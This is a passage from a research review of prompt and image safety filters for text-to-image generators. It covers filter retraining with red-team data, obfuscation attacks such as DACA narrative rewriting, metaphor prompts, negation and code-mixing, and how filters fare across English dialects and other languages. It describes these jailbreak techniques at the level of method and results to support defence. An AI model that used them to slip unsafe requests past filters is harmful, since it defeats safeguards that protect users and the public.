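| Gambling, all samples | 4,000 | 96.92 | 2.01 |
| Gambling, hard samples only | 2,080 | 89.92 | 8.77 |
| Gambling, hard and some easy | 2,740 | 98.88 | 1.50 |
| Role-play, before the update | – | 97.38 | 66.87 |
| Role-play, all samples | 4,000 | 97.62 | 1.40 |
| Role-play, hard samples only | 1,674 | 89.37 | 3.11 |
| Role-play, hard and some easy | 2,235 | 97.70 | 1.71 |

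Training on hard samples alone gave the worst result of the three mixtures for both threats. The guard missed more attacks and blocked more harmless requests. Piet and colleagues found something similar when they retrained each week on only the half of the data that their detector was least sure about. Their catch rate dropped from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of a detector they never retrained.

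AEIOU's update kept the ordinary training prompts, so it was less one-sided than training on hard samples alone. But every added prompt was a hard unsafe one, and the weight of 50 made the ordinary unsafe prompts a minority. A safer update would also add harmless prompts that resemble the attack, and would try several weights and choose the one that catches the most held-out attacks at a fixed false positive rate. Since AEIOU's directions are quick to recompute, trying a dozen weights would take little more time than trying one.

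## Prompts that hide an unsafe request in innocent wording

AEIOU's update worked on attacks that the text encoder represented as unsafe. It may not represent obfuscated prompts that way, which is probably why GuardT2I missed so many of the reworded prompts in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Red-team data should therefore be most useful for obfuscated prompts.

### Why text classifiers miss them

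Some prompts hide the request in a long story, so most of the text is harmless. Some combine things that are acceptable separately, such as a suggestive dance and a funeral. Others describe something that looks unsafe only once the generator has drawn it, such as a red liquid that viewers take for blood. A classifier could learn to recognise the story or the combination, but an ordinary user might describe the red liquid in exactly the same words.

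*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that two widely used NSFW classifiers did not group metaphorical prompts with sensitive content. The same prompt also produced nudity with some random seeds and not with others, so its label depends partly on chance. Older test collections such as I2P have this problem too. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that only 32% of the pictures generated from I2P's prompts were risky. They attribute the risky pictures from such collections mainly to unclear wording and chance. A filter trained to block every I2P prompt would learn to refuse many prompts that usually produce acceptable pictures.

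### Summarising the prompt before classifying it

In the Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), a language model rewrites an unsafe request as a longer, harmless-sounding narrative. In its inventors' tests, it got past DALL·E 3's filter more than 85% of the time. *Finding a Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing* (Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2024) describes a guard against DACA that summarises the prompt to try to remove the narrative, then classifies the summary.

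To test the idea, Cooper and colleagues took 100 unsafe prompts from an existing collection and 900 harmless ones from DiffusionDB, a large gallery of image prompts. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite all the unsafe prompts and half of the harmless ones in the style of the attack. It failed on 58, and two more served as worked examples. The remaining 940 prompts form the Adversarial Text-to-Image Prompt dataset, or ATTIP. Half were for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

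One summariser was a version of BART, a small language model, already trained to summarise chat conversations. The other was GPT-4o, which Cooper and colleagues asked to restore each prompt to its form before the attack. They also used two classifiers. The first was a small encoder model, already trained on abusive language, which they trained further on ATTIP. The second was GPT-4o with one harmless and one unsafe example in its instructions.

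The published rates fit a test set of 24 unsafe and 211 harmless prompts, so the table gives the results as counts.

| Classifier | Text it received | Unsafe prompts caught (of 24) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 211) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Full prompt | 22 | 1 | 94 |
| Encoder | BART summary | 24 | 1 | 98 |
| Encoder | GPT-4o summary | 24 | 3 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | Full prompt | 23 | 47 | 49 |
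| GPT-4o | BART summary | 18 | 4 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o summary | 19 | 4 | 81 |

The best result, an F1 score of 98%, reflects only two more correctly classified prompts than the same classifier managed without summaries, so the difference could easily be chance. The encoder did well on the full prompts after training on roughly 50 unsafe examples of the attack, so the attack data may have mattered more than the summaries. Cooper and colleagues didn't report how the encoder performed before that training, which would have settled whether it did.

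Summaries made a larger difference to GPT-4o, mostly by reducing false alarms. It blocked 47 harmless prompts when it read the full text and 4 when it read a summary. With summaries, it also missed more unsafe prompts, five or six instead of one. A summary can leave out the detail that makes a prompt unsafe, and one omitted a reference to racial segregation. Cooper and colleagues treat this as a change in the correct label, but a service that checked the summary and then generated an image from the full prompt would have let the request through.

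Like the training data of Ming and colleagues, ATTIP includes harmless prompts in the attack's style, nearly 400 of them. But its harmless and unsafe prompts came from different sources, so a classifier trained on ATTIP may still rely on other incidental differences between them. In the published examples, a harmless request for a painting keeps the painter's name after the rewriting, while the unsafe requests mention no artist. The rewriting also gave characters a race and gender, and the characters are white in that harmless example and Black in two unsafe ones. Three examples can't establish that race is linked to the label across the dataset, but anyone who trains on such data should check whether it is.

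Cooper and colleagues found that some odd words influenced the encoder. In an unsafe prompt that it classified correctly, "Today" counted most towards the unsafe label. In a harmless summary, "Gender" and "Neutral" counted as unsafe.

All the unsafe prompts in ATTIP came from one attack, DACA, a limitation Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that a small classifier can learn to recognise DACA's output from a few dozen examples, but it did not include a held-out attack or an adaptive one. Like GuardT2I's translation, a summary would do little against short prompts whose only problem is how the resulting image looks.

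### Prompts from a public competition

People can find more varied ways to disguise an unsafe request than a single attack program can. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find safe-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any harmful ones. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. One participant supplied more than a third of the pairs. According to *From Seed to Harvest*, the collection had 6,105 prompts after four rounds, 3,748 of them unique.

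In about half of the submissions, participants said they had used no particular attack. They reported using visual resemblance in 14%, an unsafe combination of safe things in 11%, and coded language in 10%. Some prompts exploited negation. Image generators often ignore words like "not", so a prompt that rules out gore can produce it.

Five professional raters judged each pair of prompt and picture. Quaye and colleagues counted a prompt or picture as safe if at least three raters called it safe, then compared these verdicts with those of five text classifiers and seven image classifiers.

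| Prompt according to people | Prompt according to classifiers | Pairs | Pictures that people rated unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 227 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 504 | 86.7 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 132 | 37.1 |
| Safe | Safe | 657 | 64.1 |

The text classifiers missed 504 of the 731 prompts that people considered unsafe, or 69%. The image classifiers missed about 14% of the unsafe pictures. Prompts that the text classifiers passed produced unsafe pictures more often than those they flagged (74% compared with 60%). Participants had chosen harmful pictures on purpose, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic. The classifiers also date from 2023.

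The organisers wanted developers to use the data to train models as well as test them, according to *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), an early description of the challenge. No published study appears to have trained a prompt filter on it. *From Seed to Harvest* used the prompts as starting points for writing more attacks, and *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used the pairs to study how people's safety judgements differ. *ART* collected a larger set of 15,607 prompts that passed three text detectors but produced images that set off at least one of three image detectors. It used this set to train attack models rather than a safety filter.

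A filter trained only on the Nibbler prompts would probably block a lot of harmless art, because the words most closely associated with sexual pictures included "art", "digital", "light" and "illustration". "Beach" and "ocean" also led to nudity. The filter would also need to be trained on harmless prompts that use the same words. The competition may already have produced some, because participants tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted only a tenth of them. The prompts that gave no harmful picture were written by the same people in the same style, but only classifiers have labelled them.

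Automated searches can supply more prompts of this kind, but the labels on those prompts are even less certain. When Ma and colleagues attacked the FLUX generator, the success rate was 59% according to one automatic judge, 50% according to another and 1% according to a third. A majority of human annotators confirmed a success in only 11% of the pairs they saw. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the automatic judges checked three pictures per prompt and so had more chances to find something harmful. Even so, a filter trained on the labels behind the 59% figure would probably block many prompts that most people consider harmless.

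### Filters that judge intent

Newer guards use language models that can consider what a whole description would look like. They need no training on attack prompts, only instructions.

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes VALOR, a system that uses a language model to rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. VALOR checks prompts for banned words, similarity to known unsafe phrases, and clashing combinations of a place and an act. It checks intent with a grammar rule that looks for words such as "forbidden" applied to an unsafe scene, because an image generator may draw what the sentence prohibits.

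On 452 prompts that Zhao and colleagues wrote to test such ambiguities, VALOR was 92% to 100% accurate. With the smallest language model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, it missed up to a third of the unsafe prompts. In a separate test of culturally inappropriate scenes, one configuration missed 11% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the harmless ones. A version that rewrote every prompt missed no unsafe prompts but had a false positive rate of 100%. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

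General-purpose models have become much better than dedicated moderation tools at recognising when individually harmless things are harmful together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested this with combinations of pictures rather than with prompts, but the reasoning required is similar.

| Guard | Harmful combinations caught (%) | Harmless combinations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
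| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4 | 3.5 |
| Tencent's moderation service | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5 | 10.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4 | 9.8 |

InternVL3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-5.4, so a service may not need the largest models. It may not need a guard that writes out its reasoning either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that, on general text prompts, reasoning guards scored only about one point higher than guards that output only a label. The advantage might be larger on disguised requests, which the paper did not measure separately.

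The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 8% to 10% of the harmless combinations, which would be far too many for a service where nearly all requests are harmless. The rate can be much lower on ordinary prompts. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, used GPT-5.2 as the prompt filter. It flagged 2 of 7,200 prompts, both of them harmless. At that rate, it would wrongly block fewer than 30 of 99,000 harmless prompts. However, the study included no disguised attacks, so it doesn't show how many of them the filter would catch.

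Attackers can also defeat a filter built on a language model. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), disguised requests for violence succeeded 97% of the time against one such filter, Qwen3Guard, and 80% against GuardT2I. Red-team data from such attacks could still improve a filter that judges intent, if the prompts contain some sign of it.

### When the text really is harmless

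By a rough estimate from the Nibbler results, a prompt filter that agreed with the human raters on every prompt would have blocked 731 prompts and stopped about 603 of the 1,073 unsafe pictures. The other 470, or 44%, came from prompts that the raters considered safe. The figure of 603 may be too high, because the raters judged each prompt together with its picture, and a shocking picture can make a prompt look worse.

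To stop the remaining pictures, the prompt filter would have to block text that people find harmless. Suppose 1,000 users send the same prompt for a party scene with spilled wine, and 50 of the resulting pictures look like a massacre. Training the filter to block that prompt would stop those 50 pictures but also block the 950 ordinary ones. An image checker that catches 90% of the bad pictures and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 45 bad pictures and block 19 ordinary ones. More attack data can't teach the prompt filter to separate the two groups, because the prompt is identical in all 1,000 cases.

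Image services already refuse many harmless requests. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one about blowing up buildings with fireworks in the game Minecraft. They tested five image services and models on a sample of these and on 1,785 harmful prompts. The safer a generator was on the harmful prompts, the more harmless ones it tended to refuse, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The web version of DALL·E 3 refused about 90% of the harmless prompts in two privacy categories. Cheng and colleagues left out innocent-looking prompts designed to produce harmful pictures, which they regard as misuse by people. A developer who retrains a filter on Nibbler-style data would therefore need to test it on such prompts as well as on harmless ones that sound dangerous.

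Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting prompts instead of refusing them often changed what users had asked for. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that avoids some unnecessary changes by generating a picture first. A model that can interpret images then examines the prompt and picture together, with instructions to change the prompt only if the picture is unsafe. The 950 users with ordinary party pictures would keep their original prompts, but the system would have to generate a second picture for the other 50.

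An innocently worded prompt can still help a guard interpret a picture. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests requests for harmless-looking pictures that someone could use to do harm. The generators refused only 2.45% of these requests. Llama Guard 4 scored 14.6 with the picture alone and 43.0 with both the picture and the prompt. Developers who collect red-team examples of this kind should therefore keep each prompt with its picture and train the guard on the pairs.

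## Dialects and other languages: what balanced retraining repairs

Many people write image prompts in a regional dialect of English, another language, or a mix of languages. A filter's training data may include few such prompts, and red-team data won't necessarily supply them, because most of it is in standard English. Kim and colleagues measured how three filters handle five English dialects, then trained a classifier on data containing different amounts of dialect.

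### The same prompts in six varieties of English

Kim and colleagues started with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English. They took 2,216 unsafe prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt, the collection by Zhang and colleagues. The other 2,400 began as MS COCO captions of everyday subjects such as animals, food and landscapes, which GPT-5.4 expanded into detailed photo descriptions. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the prompts in African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, bringing the total to 27,696. It refused to rewrite some of the unsafe prompts, and Kim and colleagues kept only those they had in all five dialects, so the most explicit categories are smaller than planned.

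All six versions of a prompt should have the same meaning, so a filter should give them the same verdict. To check the meaning, a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated the dialect prompts back into standard English. OpenAI's moderation service gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict in 98.9% of pairs. A judge model gave 94.9% of pairs the same rating on a five-point harmfulness scale, and another model found the same content in 98.5%.

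This check can't show whether the dialect prompts resemble what speakers would write. In one unsafe prompt, GPT-5.4 changed "exhausted" to "tired as hell". In a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard, it changed "dynamic jump trick" to "a sick jump trick and stuff", and one filter's score for the prompt rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Translating back into standard English would probably remove such slang, so the check could easily miss it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no native speakers reviewed the prompts. The filters may therefore be reacting partly to slang that GPT-5.4 added rather than to the dialects' own grammar and vocabulary.

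### Three filters, three patterns of error

One of the three filters is an open classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. Its model card, michellejieli's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, lists 14,317 Reddit posts as the training data and describes NSFW text as "inappropriate and unprofessional". The others are Latent Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API, which received only the text of each prompt. The table shows percentages and omits OpenAI's false positive rate because it never exceeded 0.25%.

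| Variety of English | DistilBERT TPR | DistilBERT FPR | Latent Guard TPR | Latent Guard FPR | OpenAI TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.62 | 15.58 | 37.27 | 3.79 | 30.01 |
| African American | 88.09 | 32.37 | 52.39 | 8.08 | 26.90 |
| Chicano | 76.13 | 43.75 | 45.17 | 2.83 | 28.16 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.06 | 21.29 | 41.92 | 8.62 | 28.52 |
| Indian | 69.41 | 15.70 | 34.56 | 1.29 | 29.78 |
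| Jamaican | 73.24 | 8.04 | 41.69 | 6.46 | 25.41 |

The DistilBERT classifier blocked harmless prompts nearly three times as often in Chicano English as in Standard American English, and twice as often in African American English. This may be because it was trained on Reddit posts and probably learned to associate informal writing with NSFW content. But it blocked harmless prompts about as often in Indian English as in Standard American English, and only half as often in Jamaican English.

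On African American English prompts, the classifier's TPR and FPR both rose by about 16 points, similar to the effect of lowering its threshold. A higher threshold for these prompts might undo most of the change, though the service would have to guess which dialect a user was writing in. On Chicano English prompts, the FPR rose by 28 points and the TPR by less than 5, so the classifier became much worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, which changing the threshold would not fix.

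Latent Guard caught a higher share of unsafe prompts in four of the dialects. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but catching unsafe prompts is the guard's purpose. The problem is that it also blocked harmless prompts about twice as often in African American and Singaporean English. The result for Chicano English is better, because the guard caught more unsafe prompts with no significant change in false alarms.

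OpenAI's service caught fewer unsafe prompts in all five dialects than in standard English, although the difference for Indian English was too small to be meaningful. In Jamaican English it caught about 15% fewer, a drop of 4.6 percentage points. But it missed 70% of the unsafe prompts even in standard English, so dialect is not its main weakness on this collection.

### Dialect or just unfamiliar text?

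To test whether a filter reacts badly to any unusual text, not only dialect, Kim and colleagues made misspelled versions of the standard prompts by randomly replacing, deleting and swapping letters. For each dialect prompt, a program adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled prompt's CLIP embedding was as far from the standard prompt's as the dialect prompt's was. If typos change a filter's decisions as much as dialect does, the filter is probably reacting to unfamiliar text in general.

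The table shows changes from Standard American English in percentage points, with each typo result matched to the dialect in the same row.

| Filter and measure | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, FPR | Chicano | +28.17 | −0.12 |
| DistilBERT, FPR | African American | +16.79 | +0.03 |
| Latent Guard, TPR | African American | +15.12 | −3.64 |
| Latent Guard, FPR | African American | +4.29 | +3.09 |
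| Latent Guard, FPR | Jamaican | +2.67 | +5.15 |
| OpenAI, TPR | African American | −3.11 | −1.16 |
| OpenAI, TPR | Jamaican | −4.60 | −2.79 |

Typos had almost no effect on how often the DistilBERT classifier blocked harmless prompts, so its different results on dialect prompts must come from something about the dialect itself. Noise doesn't explain Latent Guard's higher catch rate either, because typos lowered it. But typos raised Latent Guard's false positive rate about as much as dialect did, and they account for more than half of OpenAI's loss in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues describe the effect of random noise as negligible, which is true of the DistilBERT classifier's false positives but not of these last two results.

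The comparison is less reliable for unsafe prompts because a typo can break up the word a filter relies on, while a dialect version usually leaves that word intact. The program also matched distances in CLIP, which only Latent Guard uses, so the same typos may be a larger or smaller disturbance for the other two filters.

Kim and colleagues also generated pictures from all the prompts. Without a guard, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew about equally unsafe pictures from all six varieties, so a checker that sees only the picture should treat dialect speakers more evenly than a prompt filter does. PromptGuard, a built-in safeguard that adds a trained safety instruction to the prompt's embedding, made about 20% of pictures from harmless standard prompts drift well away from the request, and 40% to 50% of those from harmless dialect prompts. With Safe Latent Diffusion, a built-in safeguard that steers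 the picture while the generator removes noise, the figure stayed below 1% in every variety. But it offered much less protection, with one detector still flagging 78% to 88% of the unsafe dialect pictures, compared with 1% to 9% with PromptGuard.

### Retraining with more or less dialect

Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers on their own prompts, starting from the same small language model, DistilBERT. They set aside a tenth of the original prompts for testing, along with all five dialect versions of each, so that no test prompt also appeared in the training data in another dialect.

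Every training set contained about 4,150 prompts, so adding dialect prompts meant removing Standard American English ones. This separates the effect of the mixture from the effect of more data. The share of Standard American English ranged from 100% to one sixth, where all six varieties were equally common.

Plain training draws prompts at random and minimises the average loss. If only 1 prompt in 200 is in a dialect, the classifier can reach a very low average loss while doing badly on dialects.

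Balanced sampling keeps the unbalanced training set but changes how often the classifier trains on each prompt. Kim and colleagues divided the prompts into 12 groups, one for every combination of variety and label, such as harmless Jamaican English. Each small training batch draws equally, on average, from all 12 groups, so the classifier trains on the few dialect prompts repeatedly.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, uses the same balanced batches but also changes the goal of training. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

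minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, each group has a weight q_g, which starts at 1/12 and changes after every batch:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g)

The program rescales the weights to sum to 1, then trains on the weighted sum of the group losses. The constant η, which controls how quickly the weights change, was 0.01.

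Suppose the classifier is only guessing on harmless Jamaican prompts, which gives a loss of about 0.7, and makes almost no errors on the other 11 groups. After 100 batches, the Jamaican group's weight in training would have nearly doubled, from 8% to about 15%.

The next table gives averages over ten runs. The numbers of dialect prompts are derived from the size of the training set. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group with the most errors. The FPR gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between a dialect's false positive rate and that of Standard American English.

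| Standard English in training | Dialect prompts | Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Plain training | 68.17 | 11.47 |
| 99.5% | about 20 | Plain training | 84.58 | 5.24 |
| 99.5% | about 20 | Balanced sampling | 90.79 | 3.00 |
| 99.5% | about 20 | GroupDRO | 91.50 | 2.93 |
| 99% | about 40 | Plain training | 99.54 | 0.12 |
| 99% | about 40 | Balanced sampling | 99.65 | 0.06 |
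| 99% | about 40 | GroupDRO | 99.92 | 0.02 |
| One sixth | about 3,460 | Plain training | 99.95 | 0.00 |

The classifier trained only on standard English was 95% accurate overall but misclassified almost a third of the prompts in one group, which a developer who checked only the average could have missed. Nearly all the extra errors were harmless dialect prompts that it blocked. It caught unsafe prompts equally well in every variety.

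### Why the examples mattered more than the method

Balanced sampling produced nearly all of GroupDRO's improvement. With about 20 dialect prompts, it reduced the FPR gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points, and GroupDRO's different training objective reduced it by only another 0.07 points. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to training the classifier on the dialects as often as on standard English.

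GroupDRO probably had little training loss to act on, because a classifier can quickly memorise two or three prompts per group. GroupDRO adjusts its group weights using only that loss, so once the loss is almost zero the weights stop changing, even if the classifier still makes mistakes on new prompts from the same group.

Balanced sampling has a related weakness, because it repeats a small set of prompts many times. With about 20 dialect prompts, each would come up roughly 500 times during training instead of 3, and a gap of 3 points remained. Plain training with about 40 dialect prompts, each used only 3 times, left a gap of 0.12. New examples also helped more than copies in *Rapid Response*.

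The results varied so much between runs that the comparisons at 99.5% are only suggestive. With plain training, the gap of 5.24 points had a standard deviation of 6.80, so the advantage of balanced sampling could be chance. The benefit of including some dialect is much clearer, since the gap fell from 11.47 points with no dialect prompts to 0.12 with about 40.

Kim and colleagues consider a fully balanced training set impractical because safety data in minority dialects is scarce. Their results suggest that a developer may not need one, since about eight prompts per dialect, which a developer could collect in an afternoon, were enough in their experiments.

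A real filter would almost certainly need more, because this classification task was unusually easy. Several versions of the classifier reached at least 99.9% accuracy, which no filter achieves on realistic traffic. The different sources of the prompts are a more likely explanation than Kim and colleagues' conclusion that safe and unsafe concepts are that easy to separate. GPT-5.4 was instructed to write the harmless prompts as comma-separated keywords with photographic terms such as "35mm lens", while the published examples of unsafe prompts are ordinary sentences, so a classifier could separate the two groups by style alone.

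This would also explain why the classifier trained on standard English made its extra mistakes only on harmless dialect prompts. Rewriting a list of keywords in dialect tends to make it more like a sentence, and nearly all the sentences in the training data were unsafe. A few harmless dialect prompts would be enough to correct that association, but not necessarily enough to train a filter to tell an affectionate insult from a threat in a dialect it has seen little of in training.

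### What this means for red-team data in English

Adding English attack prompts to a filter's training data reduces the share of every other dialect and language. This needn't do much harm if each still has enough examples, as the results at 99% show. The greater danger is that a dialect or language has examples with only one label.

Red-team collections usually contain only unsafe prompts. If a developer adds 500 attacks in Jamaican English to a training set with no harmless Jamaican prompts, the filter may learn to block the dialect, just as it can learn to block an attack's style. Balanced sampling by dialect alone would make this worse, because the filter would train on those attacks more often. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by defining their groups by both variety and label. A developer should do the same, and measure the false positive rate for each dialect after retraining.

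Kim and colleagues retrained only one kind of text classifier, so we don't yet know whether dialect prompts would also help Latent Guard, which works from the shared text encoder. They also didn't test whether the balanced classifier was better or worse at recognising attacks.

### Prompts that mix languages

Kim and colleagues extended their audit of OpenAI's service to German and Arabic. The service caught 31.9% of unsafe prompts in standard German and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic, close to the 30.0% for Standard American English. The rate was 24.1% in Bavarian and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. It differed more between standard German and Bavarian than between English and either standard language.

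In countries such as India, Nigeria and Ghana, people often mix English with a local language in the same sentence. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in these three countries to collect 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful pictures from 524 participants, mostly students. To test whether mixing languages gets prompts past a filter, they used Google Translate to turn the non-English parts of the mixed-language prompts into English. They ran both versions through two text filters, Google's ShieldGemma and the Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

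| Filter | Flagged both versions (%) | Flagged only the English version (%) | Flagged only the code-mixed version (%) | Flagged neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 3.33 | 2.13 | 1.57 | 92.97 |
| Perspective API | 15.66 | 5.27 | 4.97 | 74.10 |

ShieldGemma labeled 2.13% of the prompts unsafe in English but safe when code-mixed, which is 39% of those it flagged in English. The equivalent share for the Perspective API was about 25%. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-mixed prompts can get around filters that would have stopped the English versions.

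Almost as many prompts changed in the other direction, though. In one example, a filter flagged a request for a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope, but accepted the same request with the English word. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the English versions and 4.9% of the code-mixed ones, and the Perspective API's rates were nearly equal. Code-mixing seems to reduce these filters' consistency more than their strictness. An attacker can exploit this by trying several wordings, while an ordinary user may get an unexplained refusal.

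Most of the prompts that passed weren't failures of the filters. Participants often submitted pictures because they showed stereotypes or violated local customs, which neither filter is designed to detect in a prompt. One sample prompt, "masala dose", is the name of a dish. Labelling every prompt in the collection as unsafe would teach a filter to block requests for Indian food.

### Generators that understand more languages

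For some generators, it used to matter little if a filter missed an unsafe prompt in another language. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) translated 30 unsafe English prompts into Chinese and ran them on seven image generators with all external safeguards switched off. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 28% in English to zero in Chinese, because the generator couldn't interpret the Chinese prompts and drew damaged or unrelated pictures.

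Newer generators built on multimodal language models, which handle text and pictures in one system, did understand Chinese. Given Chinese prompts, 18% of Janus's pictures and 24% of VILA-U's were unsafe. Both rates were lower than in English, where all five generators of this type were at 30% or more, so their understanding of Chinese was probably still incomplete.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that interpret images. Attacks that put harmful text into an image succeeded less often in non-English scripts, mainly because the models failed to recognise the text.

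A service that upgrades its generator can therefore become less safe even if its filter works as before. After an upgrade, the red team should retry prompts in other languages that used to produce nothing harmful. A filter that uses the generator's text encoder might adapt more easily, since the generator can follow a Chinese prompt only if the encoder captures its meaning. Nobody appears to have tested this with Latent Guard, GuardT2I or AEIOU.

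### Guards trained on many languages

The best-developed multilingual guards come from chat models. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. Of these, 1.47 million come from machine translations of an English safety collection, and most of the rest are real conversations. On the translated test set, PolyGuard's F1 score was 87%, compared with 68% for Llama Guard 3. On a different set of attacks, its score fell from 94% for the English originals to about 88% for code-mixed versions.

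Translating a collection of safe and unsafe prompts gives every language examples with both labels. An image service could do the same with its red-team prompts and their matched safe prompts, except for prompts made of nonsense tokens, which can't be translated.

But translation can't supply what the English collection lacks. Kumar and colleagues gave the translations the same labels as the English originals, but what counts as harmful can vary by place. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, some Nigerian participants considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because of its association with witchcraft. When Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard only on translations, it did slightly better on the translated test set than when they included other data, but it caught fewer unsafe samples in a group of outside test sets (79.8% compared with 81.3%).

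Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Nearly half of its 1.19 million training samples are in Chinese or English, and another 11 languages account for most of the rest, which leaves under 6% for more than 100 languages. Its developers translated data into only 15 additional languages, so for most of the 119, the guard probably relies on what the underlying language model had already learned.

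Transfer between languages can work quite well. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic text. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 91.5% in English and 83.6% in the group of less common languages. WildGuard, an earlier guard, scored 93.9% in English but only 37.5% in the less common languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a much smaller guard that covers 100 languages after training on 13. Its developers chose the 13 by grouping languages that a multilingual model represents in similar ways, so that training on one would help with others in its group.

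The gaps are larger on harder tests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested PolyGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard on hate speech in 11 languages. The hateful statements contained no slurs or explicit insults, while the harmless ones superficially resembled hate, for example by quoting it to object to it. In nine of the languages, both guards had an average AUROC of 81%. In Arabic it was 59%, and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet it was 54%, barely better than guessing. Individual native speakers scored 86% and 92% on a comparable measure.

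PolyGuard's training languages include Arabic and Hindi, so training on a language doesn't guarantee that a guard can judge it. The alphabet may explain part of the problem with Hindi. A translation program would normally produce Hindi in its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters and would presumably write image prompts that way too. Developers built the guards to judge requests to chat models, not hate speech, so the guards might do better on their intended task.

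Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters block harmless speech and miss harmful speech for the same reason, because they classify a message by its form instead of by what it does. PolyGuard, for example, flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic statements, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi.

### Tests on chat and tests on images

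Some newer guards judge both pictures and text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one with four billion parameters that covers 12 languages. Its average F1 score was 85% on prompts in seven multilingual collections, the same as Qwen3Guard's, and 81% on two collections that combine pictures with text. Because these tests are separate, they don't show how well the guard judges a picture together with a prompt in Thai. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another such guard, also uses text collections for its multilingual tests.

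The table lists what each guard judged in the tests that went beyond standard English.

| Guard | Languages or varieties | Material |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 languages | Chat |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects claimed | Chat and other online text |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 12 languages | Text, with pictures tested separately |
| SingGuard | Languages in PolyGuard's test set and RTP-LX | Text, with pictures tested separately |
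| DistilBERT classifier, Latent Guard | Five English dialects | Image prompts |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Five English dialects, German, Bavarian, two kinds of Arabic | Image prompts |
| ShieldGemma, Perspective API | English mixed with other languages | Image prompts |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Prompts from India, Nigeria and Ghana | Finished pictures |

The image safety checker ShieldGemma 2 rated as safe 55.5% of the pictures that participants had submitted to Rastogi and colleagues. It had only three categories (violence, sexual content and dangerous content), so it had none for a picture that mocked a religious ritual. Adding prompts in more languages to its training data wouldn't change this, because the checker would also need labelled pictures and a category for that kind of harm.

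## Image safety checkers and the pictures they miss

An image safety checker normally judges only the picture, so dialect, translation and innocent wording in the prompt can affect it only by changing what the generator draws. Its mistakes come from features of the picture, such as an unfamiliar style or a busy background, or from rules that leave out a kind of harm.

### Comparing a picture with fixed concepts

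Stable Diffusion came with an image safety checker in 2022, but its developers didn't document how the checker worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed the method from the code.

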